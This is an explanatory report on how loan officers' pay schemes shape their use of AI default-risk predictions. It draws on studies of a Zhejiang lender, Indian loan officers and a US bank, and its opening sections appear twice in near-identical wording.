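# How paying decision-makers on loan repayment changes their use of AI risk predictions

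## How a loan decision with an AI risk prediction works

A lender earns interest when a borrower repays and can lose much of the loan when a borrower defaults, or stops paying as agreed. Lenders have long estimated the chance of default from data about the applicant, and machine-learning models now do much of that estimating. Many lenders still leave the final decision to a loan officer, who sees the model's estimate before deciding. Some officers are paid the same whatever they decide, some earn more when they approve more loans, and some earn more when their borrowers repay. Rather little research has examined whether paying officers for repayment changes how they use the model's estimate or leads to better loans for the lender, and both questions remain open.

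### From application to repayment

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process at one lender in Zhejiang Province, China, whose clients are small business owners. Clients apply through an app, a website or a branch. A customer officer, who works on the sales side, helps with the form and collects personal details and the business's financial statements. The AI system combines these with more than 20,000 variables from other sources, including the central bank's credit registry and records of the applicant's own spending. Its core is gradient boosting, a statistical method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The system produces a risk prediction, which is the estimated chance that the borrower will default.

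The AI turns its risk prediction into a recommendation by comparing it with a cutoff set by the lender's policy. It recommends rejection if the predicted risk is above the cutoff and approval otherwise. In both cases, it also proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. A profit-seeking lender would set the cutoff near the break-even default risk, which is the default probability at which the expected profit from approving a loan is zero.

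The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who reads the AI's report and spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the customer officer. The loan officer approves or rejects, sets the terms, and has to write down the reasons. Officers use this freedom generously. Across the 18,490 approved loans that Chen and colleagues studied, officers granted about 162,000 yuan on average where the AI had proposed 127,000, and charged 14.5% interest where it had proposed 18.2%. In 61% of those loans the AI had recommended rejection. (That is not the share of AI rejections that officers reversed, since the company keeps no records of the applicants it turned away.)

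After approval, the borrower draws on the credit line, typically several times, and a separate department sets the repayment schedule. A payment more than ten days late counts as a default. The customer officer calls the borrower first, debt collectors take over if that fails, and the lender sues as a last resort. An officer may therefore wait many months to learn how a loan turned out, and will have decided hundreds of others in the meantime. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024.

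*Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes a different process at other lenders, in which a scorecard gives the borrower a preliminary risk rating, a manager adjusts that rating, and the bank bases its decision on the adjusted rating. In Zhejiang, the person decides what to do about the prediction without changing it.

### Following, discounting and overriding

If the AI predicts a 30% chance that a borrower will default and the lender's cutoff is 20%, the AI recommends rejection. The loan officer can follow the recommendation by rejecting the application or override it by approving the loan.

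Discounting is about belief. It means giving the prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. If the officer had an estimate of her own before seeing the AI's, the weight she gives the AI is

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{own estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{own estimate}}$$

Suppose she estimated the risk at 10% from the file alone, and the AI's record is good enough that she should move three quarters of the way towards its prediction, to 25%. She moves only to 14%, so *w* is 0.2 when it should be 0.75. The loan looks acceptable at 14%, so she approves it, discounting the prediction and overriding the recommendation. Discounting doesn't always lead to an override. If she had started at 18% and moved a quarter of the way, she would have reached 21% and rejected the application, following the recommendation even though she discounted the prediction.

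The reverse case matters more for the question of pay. An officer can fully believe the AI's 30% risk prediction and still approve the loan, because her bonus depends on how many loans she approves or because the applicant is a friend. It is hard to tell from the approval alone whether an officer distrusted the AI or had another reason to approve.

Experimenters partly solve this problem by asking for two decisions. In the loan task of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants saw eleven facts about an applicant, such as income and loan amount, and judged whether the person was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. This shows when people switch, but yes-or-no answers miss any change of belief too small to change the decision. The Zhejiang lender has no record of a first decision because its officers read the AI's report before they meet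 the applicant. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered bank trial with an intervention period from September 2025 to September 2026, is designed to record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final action separately.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following the AI's advice when one's own judgment would have been better, and underreliance means rejecting the advice when the AI would have been better. Neither definition can be applied to individual loans.

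If the AI accurately predicts a 30% risk of default, seven in ten such borrowers repay, so a single repaid loan is weak evidence that the officer was right to override the prediction. If she rejects the application, there is no repayment to observe. Her reasons are hidden too. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) goes through the combinations of prediction and decision for a lender whose AI flags some predictions as uncertain. An officer who denies a loan despite a favourable prediction may know something the model did not, be prejudiced, or dislike uncertain predictions. An officer who agrees with a favourable prediction may have checked it against the file or accepted it without checking.

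Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a definition that works over many decisions. They count only the cases where the person's own judgment and the AI's recommendation differ, and define reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI in those cases:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

Here *a* is the final decision, *y*^AI is the AI's recommendation, and *y*^H is the person's own prior judgment. The benchmark is how often an ideally rational person with the same information would follow the AI. Following it more often than that is overreliance, and less often is underreliance.

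An invented example shows why the change matters. An officer and an AI disagree on 100 applications. The AI is right in 60 of them and the officer in 40, nothing in the files indicates which are which, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. The best policy is to follow the AI every time and be right in 60. Suppose the officer follows it 80 times, with no skill in choosing when. She is right in 48 of those and in 8 of the 20 overrides, or 56 in all. She follows the AI too little, but classifying her mistakes one by one suggests overreliance, because she followed 32 wrong recommendations and overrode only 12 right ones. A manager who relied on that count and told her to be more sceptical would make her decisions worse. Guo and colleagues argue that published studies have run into this contradiction.

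An officer can follow the AI as often as she should but on the wrong loans, and Guo and colleagues measure the resulting loss separately. Choosing the right loans seems to matter in practice. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the researcher Tian Lu reports that in a field experiment with loan evaluators, the gains came from a few well-chosen corrections, and excessive disagreement made decisions worse.

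Which decision counts as "better" depends on whose interests are used to judge it, and pay affects what is in the officer's interest. An officer who earns a bonus for each approval may benefit from overriding half of the AI's rejections. She underrelies on the AI only by the lender's standard, which is the one used in the rest of this report.

### How much money, and for what

Fixed pay does not depend on the loan officer's decision. Volume pay rises with the number or size of the loans the officer approves. Lender-aligned pay depends on whether the borrower repays, but how closely it matches the lender's profit depends on its terms. For example, if officers receive a bonus for each repaid loan and no deduction for a default, approving a loan can't reduce their pay.

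A payment scheme for loan officers has two features that people often confuse. The stakes are how much the officer gains or loses by the outcome, and the direction is which outcome earns the money. Raising a bonus from $5 to $50 per approved loan changes only the stakes, and paying the $5 for repaid loans instead of approved ones changes the direction. There is no reason to expect the two changes to have the same effect. Higher stakes could make an officer more careful about whatever already earns the bonus, while a new direction changes which borrowers are worth approving.

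In the most direct experiment on the subject, *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, with an AI's predictions of default to help them. According to Altiorem's summary, also titled *Preference for explainable AI*, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the other a bonus of $1.00 that depended on repayment. The second group had something to lose, a reason to care about repayment in particular, and the chance to earn twice as much. Any of these could cause a difference in behaviour between the groups. Separating them would take at least one more group, such as one with a $10 bonus on repayment.

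### Why a person stays in the process

At the Zhejiang lender, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and the AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the company then brought officers back. Regulators capped its interest rate at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset a high risk with a high interest rate. Competition also pushed the company towards a broader set of small businesses, for which soft information matters more.

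Soft information is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into data, such as an impression from an interview. The officers' notes contain plenty of it. One officer wrote that a borrower's son strongly supports the family business and might help with repayment. Another explained that a rise in debt came from renovating a homestead, and that the work is finished.

Unusual cases are another reason to keep a person in the decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a scheme in which an officer with final authority can consider exceptions such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship. The officer can also suspend the AI's use after finding systematic bias, which suggests that people are also kept involved for accountability, a reason that has little to do with accuracy. Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, argue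 that regulation and public expectations keep people in the process even where the AI predicts very well.

The evidence is less settled on whether the person improves the loans. Chen and colleagues estimate an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan on the officers' terms and 12,109 on the AI's, but the officer's changes lowered the profit in about 43% of loans. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. *Rise of the Machines* made a different comparison, between an algorithm alone and a human underwriting process, in a randomized experiment in US-style auto lending. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates.

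## How a loan decision with an AI risk prediction works

A lender earns interest when a borrower repays and can lose much of the money when a borrower defaults (stops paying as agreed). Lenders have long estimated the chance of default from data about the applicant, and machine-learning models now do much of that estimating. Many lenders still leave the final decision to an employee, the loan officer, who sees the model's estimate first. Some loan officers earn the same whatever they decide, some earn more when they approve more loans, and some earn more when their borrowers repay. It is still unclear whether paying officers for repayment changes how they use the AI's estimate or gives the lender better loans, and there is relatively little research on either question.

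### From application to repayment

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole loan decision process at one lender in Zhejiang Province, China, whose clients are small business owners. Applicants apply through an app, a website or a branch. A customer officer, who works on the sales side, helps with the form and collects personal details and the business's financial statements. The AI system combines these with more than 20,000 variables from other sources, including the central bank's credit registry and records of the applicant's spending. Its methods include gradient boosting, a statistical technique that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The system produces a risk prediction, which is its estimate of the chance that the applicant will default.

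To turn a risk prediction into a recommendation, the AI compares the predicted default risk with a cutoff set by the lender's policy. It recommends rejection if the risk is above the cutoff and approval otherwise. In both cases, it also proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. A profit-seeking lender would set the cutoff near the break-even default risk, which is the default probability at which the expected profit from approving a loan is zero.

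The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who reads the AI's report and spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the customer officer. The loan officer approves or rejects, sets the terms, and has to write down the reasons. Officers use this freedom generously. Across the 18,490 approved loans that Chen and colleagues studied, officers granted about 162,000 yuan on average where the AI had proposed 127,000, and charged 14.5% interest where it had proposed 18.2%. In 61% of those loans the AI had recommended rejection. (That is not the share of AI rejections that officers reversed, since the company keeps no records of the applicants it turned away.)

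After approval, the borrower draws on the credit line four times on average, and a separate department sets the repayment schedule. A payment more than ten days late counts as a default. The customer officer calls the borrower first, debt collectors take over if that fails, and the lender sues as a last resort. So an officer may wait many months to learn how a loan turned out, and will have decided hundreds of others in the meantime. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024.

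Other lenders use human judgment at a different stage. In the process that *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes, a scorecard gives the borrower a preliminary risk rating, a manager adjusts that rating, and the bank bases its decision on the adjusted rating. In Zhejiang, the person doesn't change the prediction but decides how to act on it.

### Following, discounting and overriding

If the AI predicts that a borrower has a 30% risk of default and the lender's cutoff is 20%, the AI recommends rejecting the application. The loan officer can follow that recommendation by rejecting the application or override it by approving the loan.

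Discounting is about belief. It means giving the prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. If the officer had an estimate of her own before seeing the AI's, the weight she gives the AI is

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{own estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{own estimate}}$$

Suppose she estimates a 10% risk from the file, and the AI's record is good enough that she should move three quarters of the way towards its prediction of 30%, to 25%. She moves only to 14%, so $w$ is 0.2 when it should be 0.75. The loan looks acceptable at 14%, so she approves it, which means she has discounted the prediction and overridden the recommendation. Discounting doesn't always lead to an override. If she had started at 18% and moved a quarter of the way, she would have reached 21% and rejected the application, following the recommendation even though she discounted the prediction.

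The reverse case matters more for the question of pay. An officer can completely believe the AI's 30% risk prediction and still approve the loan, because her bonus depends on how many loans she approves or because the applicant is a friend. It is hard to tell from the approval alone whether she distrusted the AI.

Some experiments ask for two decisions, one before the AI's advice and one after, to show whether people change their answers. In the loan task of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants saw eleven facts about an applicant, such as income and loan amount, and decided whether the person was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Yes-or-no answers don't capture changes in belief that are too small to change the decision. The Zhejiang lender's officers read the AI's report before they meet the applicant, so they never give an answer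 without the AI's input. The plan for a registered bank trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, is to record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final action separately. Its intervention period runs from September 2025 to September 2026.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following the AI's advice when one's own judgment would have been better, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when the AI would have been better. Neither definition can be applied to individual loans.

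If the AI's estimate of a 30% default risk is accurate, seven in ten such borrowers repay, so a single repaid loan is weak evidence that the officer was right to override the AI. If she rejects the application, there is no repayment to observe. The lender also can't see the officer's reasons. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines the combinations of prediction and decision for a lender whose AI flags some predictions as uncertain. An officer who overrides a favourable prediction and denies the loan may know something the model did not, may be prejudiced, or may dislike uncertain predictions. An officer who agrees with a favourable prediction may have checked it against the file or accepted it without checking.

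Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a definition that works over many decisions. They count only the cases where the person's own judgment and the AI's recommendation differ, and define reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI in those cases:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation, and $y^{H}$ is the person's own prior judgment. The benchmark is the rate at which an ideally rational person with the same information would follow the AI's recommendation. A person who follows it more often than that overrelies on the AI, and one who follows it less often underrelies.

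Counting a loan officer's mistakes can make her seem to rely on an AI too much when she relies on it too little. Suppose she and the AI disagree on 100 applications. The AI is right in 60 and she is right in 40, nothing in the files indicates which are which, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Her best policy is to follow the AI every time and be right in 60. Instead, she follows it in 80 cases, chosen without any skill, and overrides it in the other 20. She is right in 48 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, or 56 in total. Most of her mistakes look like overreliance, because she followed a wrong recommendation 32 times and overrode a right one only 12 times. But she would do better by following the AI more often, and if a manager saw the tally and told her to be more sceptical, her decisions would get worse. Guo and colleagues argue that published studies have run into this contradiction.

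An officer can also follow the AI as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure the resulting loss separately, and it seems to matter in lending. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the researcher Tian Lu reports that in a field experiment with loan evaluators, the gains came from a small set of well-chosen corrections, and disagreeing with the AI too often made decisions worse.

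What counts as a better decision depends on the standard used to judge it. An officer who earns a bonus for each approval and overrides half of the AI's rejections may be acting in her own interest. She relies too little on the AI by the lender's standard, which is the relevant one for loan quality, but perhaps not by her own.

### How much money, and for what

Fixed pay does not depend on the decision. Volume pay rises with the number or size of the loans an officer approves. Lender-aligned pay depends on whether the borrower repays, and its terms determine how closely it matches the lender's profit. If an officer earns a bonus for each repaid loan but has nothing deducted for a default, approving a loan can't reduce the officer's pay.

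Payment schemes for loan officers differ in their stakes, meaning how much the officer gains or loses by the outcome, and in their direction, meaning which outcome earns the money. People often confuse the two. Raising a bonus from $5 to $50 per approved loan changes only the stakes, while paying the $5 for each repaid loan instead changes the direction. There is no reason to expect both changes to have the same effect. Higher stakes could make an officer more careful about whatever already pays, while a new direction changes which borrowers are worth approving.

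The most direct experiment on the subject, Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), varied both the size of the bonus and whether it depended on repayment. Participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, with an AI's default predictions to help them. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the other a bonus of $1.00 that depended on repayment. The second group had something to lose, a reason to care about repayment in particular, and the chance to earn twice as much. Any of these could explain a difference in behaviour between the groups. Separating them would take at least one more group, such as one with a $10 bonus on repayment.

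### Why a person stays in the process

Loan officers at the Zhejiang lender made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and the AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought back human officers for two reasons, according to Chen and colleagues. Regulators capped the company's interest rate at 24%, which limited the AI's ability to offset high risk by charging more interest. Competition also pushed the company towards a broader set of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

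Soft information is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into data, such as an impression from an interview. The officers' notes contain plenty of it. In one note, an officer wrote that a borrower's son strongly supports the family business and might help repay the loan. In another, an officer explained that a borrower's debt rose because of a homestead renovation that is now complete.

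A related reason to keep a person involved is to handle unusual cases. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a scheme in which an officer with final authority can weigh exceptions such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship. The human in charge can also pause use of the AI if they find systematic bias. This power is closer to accountability, which is another reason to keep a person involved. Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021) argue in *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations* that regulation and public expectations require human involvement even where the AI predicts much better than it does in most current uses.

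It is less clear whether the person improves the loans. Chen and colleagues estimate an average profit per loan of 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and 12,109 yuan on the AI's, but the officer's changes lowered the profit in about 43% of loans. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment in auto lending, found that an algorithm alone produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than a human underwriting process. The algorithm's advantage was larger at underwriting thresholds where the underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

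Such conflicts are easy to find at the Zhejiang company. Until July 2024, it did not explicitly count loan quality when it evaluated its officers, and the number of approved loans was a key target. A large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues or came from the same hometown as the borrower added less profit to the AI's recommendations. Chen and colleagues also suggest that officers may revise recommendations mainly to show that they are worth employing. Pay that depends on repayment discourages officers from approving loans just to meet targets, but it is much less clear that it would stop them from revising recommendations to look useful.

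### What researchers have tested

Very few studies both vary repayment-linked pay and provide AI advice. Chan's experiment does, and it assigned the pay at random. The other direct evidence comes from the Zhejiang lender, which on July 1, 2024 began evaluating its officers on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans from the previous 12 months, weighted equally. The lender had no randomized comparison group, so differences between the two halves of the year could also reflect other changes.

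In *Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Luong, Kumar and Lang ran an experiment close to Chan's. They paid participants to evaluate loan applications with an AI's help, and found that profits rose most when a good AI was combined with well-designed organizational practices. Incentive alignment is among the paper's keywords, so Chan's experiment may not be the only one of its kind. In a 2021 experiment, the same researchers rewarded and penalized participants for their performance, but varied the bias of the AI's predictions rather than the incentives.

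Field experiments with working lenders have mostly varied something other than pay. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, varied discretion by giving half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. Lu varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main reasons. Experiments on algorithmic advice in general, such as *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, study rewards directly. Applying their results to lending requires care, because a loan officer learns the outcome of a loan late, seldom learns whether applicants she rejected would have repaid, and can lose far more on a bad loan than she forgoes by rejecting a good one.

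## How pay sets the default risk a loan officer will accept

A lender usually loses far more on a default than it earns from a borrower who repays, so lending to someone who will probably repay can still lose money on average. These two amounts determine the highest default risk the lender can accept. A loan officer who makes the same calculation with her own pay instead of the lender's profit may reach a different decision from the same risk prediction.

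### The lender's rule

Let *G* be the lender's gain if the borrower repays, *L* its loss if the borrower defaults, and *p* the default risk. Approving the loan earns the lender, on average,

$$(1-p)G - pL$$

and rejecting it earns nothing. Approval is therefore worthwhile when

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even default risk. For example, a $10,000 loan might earn the lender $1,200 if the borrower repays and cost it $6,000 if the borrower defaults (the lender recovers the other $4,000 through early instalments and debt collection). The break-even risk is then 1,200/7,200, or 16.7%. If the AI predicts a 30% risk, approving the loan loses $960 on average, even though the borrower will probably repay.

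The cut-off depends only on the ratio of *G* to *L*. Here one default cancels the profit from five good loans, so more than five in six borrowers must repay for the lender to profit. The ratio differs between loans. If the lender could charge enough interest to earn $2,400 on the same loan, it could accept a default risk of up to 28.6%.

### The officer's own cut-off

Suppose the officer earns *a* if she approves and the borrower repays, *b* if she approves and the borrower defaults, and *c* if she rejects. As long as *a* is larger than *b*, approving pays her more on average when

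$$p < \frac{a-c}{a-b}$$

The table applies this to the $10,000 loan under five payment schemes, assuming the officer believes the AI's prediction, cares only about money, and minds losing a dollar as much as she likes gaining one.

| Officer's pay | Highest default risk she accepts | Her average pay from approving at 30% | Her decision at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | Pay sets none | No change | Could go either way |
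| $50 per approval | Any | $50 | Approve |
| $50 per repaid loan, no penalty | Any short of certain default | $35 | Approve |
| $50 for repayment, $50 penalty for default | 50% | $20 | Approve |
| $50 for repayment, $250 penalty for default | 16.7% | −$40 | Reject |

The third scheme has no penalty for defaults, so it leads to almost the same decisions as paying for every approval, even though it appears to reward good lending. The fourth scheme penalizes defaults too lightly, which gives the officer a reason to approve every loan with a default risk between 16.7% and 50%. The lender loses money on those loans on average.

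Only the last scheme matches the lender's cut-off, because $50 and $250 are in the same ratio as $1,200 and $6,000. It gives the officer about 4% of the lender's gain or loss. A bonus of $5 and a penalty of $25 would produce the same cut-off with a tenth of the money at stake. So a repayment bonus may not align with the lender's profit, and making it bigger doesn't fix the problem.

The lender could also reach the right cut-off without a penalty, by keeping the $50 repayment bonus and paying the officer about $42 for each rejection. But she could then earn nearly as much by rejecting all applicants without opening a file as by assessing them.

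A cap on approvals also changes which loans the officer approves under the third scheme. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 50 have a default risk of 5%, 30 have a risk of 15%, and 20 have a risk of 30%. The officer expects to earn $47.50 from a borrower in the safest group and $35 from one in the riskiest, so if she may approve only 80, she starts with the safest and rejects everyone at 30%. Her choices match the lender's only because the cap is 80. With a cap of 90 she would approve ten of the 30% loans, and with a cap of 60 she would reject twenty profitable borrowers. The cap gives her a reason to rank applicants by risk, and the AI's predictions help her do that, but whoever sets the cap decides where she stops. An officer on volume pay has no reason to rank them, even with a cap, because she earns $50 for every approval.

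### An experiment with Indian loan officers

Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested contracts of this kind on about 200 loan officers from Indian commercial banks, whose median experience was ten years. The officers judged real applications for unsecured small-business loans that a lender had already processed. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, so they could pay officers based on loan outcomes right after each session. The six files in each session were four loans that performed, one that defaulted, and one application the lender had turned down, which counted as a bad loan. The officers did not know this mix.

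The published article compares three contracts. An earlier draft with the same title (Cole, Kanz and Klapper 2011) also reports results for two bonuses that officers earned only on repaid loans, with no penalty. The first three columns of figures below come from the study, in rupees, and the last two are calculated from them. For scale, the median participant earned about 125 rupees an hour.

| Contract | Approve, borrower repays | Approve, borrower defaults | Reject | Officer's cut-off | Gain from rejecting a loan that would default |
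|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 | 33% | 100 |
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | None | −20 |
| Small repayment bonus | 50 | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Large repayment bonus | 100 | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

Even the high-powered contract let officers accept more risk than was best for the lender. In the 2011 draft, Cole and colleagues put the lender's most profitable cut-off at a default risk of 10% to 12%, assuming 12% interest and a 10% recovery on defaulted loans. The break-even formula gives a similar cut-off of 11.8%, based on a gain of 12 or a loss of 90 on a loan of 100. An officer with a cut-off of 33% would still approve many loans that the lender should refuse. But the high-powered contract paid ten times the baseline reward for catching a bad loan, which gave officers a much stronger incentive to read the file.

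Officers did read more. Under the high-powered contract they opened about 0.4 more sections of each file than under the baseline, against an overall average of about five. In other sessions they received 108 rupees to spend on information and paid three rupees for each section beyond the basics. There, high-powered pay led them to open about 0.3 more sections per file and spend roughly one rupee more. (The article's text describes this second increase as 0.8 to 1.2 sections, but the same estimates appear in a later table as rupees spent, which fits the price of a section.)

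The loans improved too, though the estimates are imprecise. High-powered pay lowered approvals of loans that went on to default by 11 percentage points in one specification and by a statistically insignificant 6 points in another, which compared each officer with herself and each file with itself. Approvals of good loans hardly changed, which suggests better judgment, because officers who had only become more cautious would have rejected more good borrowers too. The lender's profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, between 2% and 3% of the median loan. But in the sessions where officers paid for information, the gain was only about $40 per approved loan, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though they read more.

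Volume pay raised approvals by about 8 percentage points from a baseline of 71%. Cole and colleagues write in their introduction that volume pay cut profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size, but their main estimates show no significant change. Profit clearly fell only in the sessions with paid information, where it dropped by $166 per approved loan. The average loan in this pool was profitable, which limits the losses from extra approvals.

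The two repayment bonuses directly test the third scheme in the earlier example. In the 2011 draft, the 50-rupee bonus raised approvals by 10 to 14 percentage points and the 100-rupee bonus by 13 to 16, so both raised approvals more than volume pay did. The 100-rupee bonus also lowered profit per approved loan by $270 to $300.

The volume bonus was only 20 rupees, so this doesn't show that a repayment bonus is worse than a volume bonus of the same size. The simple formula can't explain the difference, because it predicts that officers will approve practically everyone under all three contracts. Even on volume pay, they turned down about one application in six, and Cole and colleagues attribute such restraint to concern for careers and reputation. Suppose an officer values the harm a default does to her reputation at *R* rupees. Her cut-off is then *v*/*R* with a volume bonus of *v*, and *v*/(*v*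 + *R*) with a repayment bonus of *v*. If *R* is an invented 100 rupees, the cut-offs are 20% for the volume bonus, 33% for the small repayment bonus and 50% for the large one, the same order as the approval rates. A volume bonus would always give a higher cut-off than a repayment bonus of the same size. On this account, raising a repayment bonus makes an officer less careful, because the extra money outweighs more of her worry about defaults.

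### Does pay change what officers believe?

Officers in the Indian experiment also rated each applicant on 15 criteria, and these ratings did not affect their pay. The ratings therefore provide some evidence on whether pay changes an officer's view of the borrower as well as her decision.

Volume pay raised the ratings by about 0.15 standard deviations in the published article, but the effect disappears once the comparison is between the same officers and the same files. The repayment bonuses had a more robust effect. With those controls, ratings in the 2011 draft were 0.16 standard deviations higher under the small bonus and 0.30 higher under the large one, and bad loans were inflated more than good ones.

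Cole and colleagues offer several explanations for inflated ratings. Officers who read less find fewer warning signs. They may also worry that approving a loan they rated poorly would hurt their reputation, or they may think wishfully because they don't like to believe they are approving bad loans. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. If wishful thinking plays a part, an officer with a one-sided bonus might come to regard an AI's 30% prediction as too pessimistic. Her pay would then lead her to discount the prediction as well as override the recommendation.

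### Officers against a scoring model

The closest thing to an AI in the Indian study is a statistical scoring model that Cole and colleagues describe in the 2011 draft. They fitted it to 353 of the loans and compared its predictions for the remaining loans with the officers' decisions. An officer scored 1 when she disagreed with the model and was right, −1 when she disagreed and was wrong, and 0 when she agreed.

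In the sessions where officers had to pay for information, high-powered pay raised this score by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the model's cut-off. The gain shrank to 0.05 and lost statistical significance when the analysis controlled for differences between officers. In the sessions where information was free, there was no significant gain. This is weak evidence that officers' scrutiny under high-powered pay adds something a model lacks. The officers never saw the model's predictions, so the comparison measures their independent judgment. An officer who knew the prediction might have used it well, ignored it, or stopped reading the file.

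### Late pay and limited losses

A bonus for repayment has to come late, because nobody knows at approval whether the borrower will repay. If the bonus and the penalty are equally delayed, the officer discounts both by the same proportion, and the default risk she will accept stays the same. But she has less reason to put effort into reading the file, because the effort comes now and the rewards come later. Cole and colleagues found that officers put in less effort when payment was postponed by three months. Immediate high-powered pay raised spending on information by 0.8 to 1.2 rupees per file relative to the baseline, while the same pay three months later did not raise it significantly. Approvals and profits also moved in the expected direction, but those differences could be due to chance.

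Delay can also move the cut-off if only part of the pay is late. Suppose the officer earns $50 on approval but must return it and pay another $250 if the borrower defaults. If she gives the later loss its full weight, her cut-off is 16.7%. If she gives it half weight, because she is impatient or expects to have left the bank by then, her cut-off rises to 33%, and approving the loan with a 30% risk becomes worthwhile for her.

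Delaying pay also weakens the bad incentive created by paying for volume. Approved loans earned $55 less profit per loan than the baseline under deferred volume pay, compared with $166 less under immediate volume pay, although the difference between the two is only borderline significant.

The effect of a penalty also depends on how much of it the bank can collect. Loan officers decide on sums much larger than any penalty a bank could enforce against them, and economists call this limit on their losses limited liability. The officer in the earlier example earns $50 for a repaid loan and owes $250 for a default. If her total bonus can't fall below zero and she has earned $100 so far, the most she can lose is $100, and her cut-off is 33%. If she has earned nothing, she has nothing to lose from a default and has a reason to approve anyone. As her bonus grows over the year, she could therefore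 reject a loan in December that she would have approved in January.

The high-powered contract in India had this weakness because an officer's incentive pay for a session could not go below zero. In one variant, the researchers therefore gave officers 200 rupees at the start, enough to cover the worst possible session. Officers seem to have worked harder as a result. In the 2011 draft, they spent more time on each file than under the ordinary high-powered contract, but the published article reports the differences in effort as statistically insignificant. Profit did not noticeably improve.

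Penalizing an officer for defaults can also make her too careful. If losing a dollar troubles her twice as much as gaining one pleases her, the $250 penalty feels like $500 and her cut-off drops from 16.7% to 9%. She would then reject borrowers with risks between those two figures, even though the lender would make money on them on average. A lender that knows only its own gains and losses can't rule out this excess caution, because the right penalty depends partly on how the officer feels about risk.

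### From salary to volume pay at an American bank

In 2005, one of the largest US commercial banks moved about half of its small-business loan officers in New England from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a monthly bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans, a quarter on the speed of decisions, and none on repayment. The other officers stayed on a fixed salary, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after the change, across more than 30,000 applications. The bank assigned officers according to which of two old personnel databases held their records. The assignment wasn't random, but the two groups' applications and decisions looked alike in 2004.

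*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013), a draft of the study, reported that paying loan officers by volume increased originations by 31%, loan size by 15% and the likelihood of default by 28%. The published version, *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018), gives the same figures for originations and loan size but puts the increase in defaults at 24%. The absolute increase in defaults was small, at an estimated 1.2 percentage points in the draft. In the raw data, 5.2% of the bonus group's loans were in default within a year, compared with 4.2% in the comparison group.

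Even so, officers on volume pay took more risk than the bank should have accepted. According to the 2013 draft, their loans did not lose money on average. But they made many more loans with a high predicted default risk, at almost the same interest rates as safer loans, and under reasonable assumptions about recovery the bank lost money on the riskier loans. This is consistent with volume pay having pushed the officers' cut-off above the bank's.

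Officers on volume pay were more likely to approve loans in the second half of the month, when an additional loan earned them a larger bonus. Officers on salary showed no such pattern. Some officers may have taken the new pay as a hint from management to lend more freely, which would explain some of the riskier approvals but explains the timing less well. The bank had planned to extend volume pay to all officers in 2006, but after the pilot's poor results it returned them all to fixed salaries.

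Volume pay encourages loan officers to look for new clients, which they have little reason to do if the bank pays them only for repayment. Heider and Inderst analyse the case of a bank that needs its officers both to find borrowers and to pass on soft information about them. In the published version of the New England study, officers on volume pay attracted new applications, although the 2013 draft found no significant change in the number of applications.

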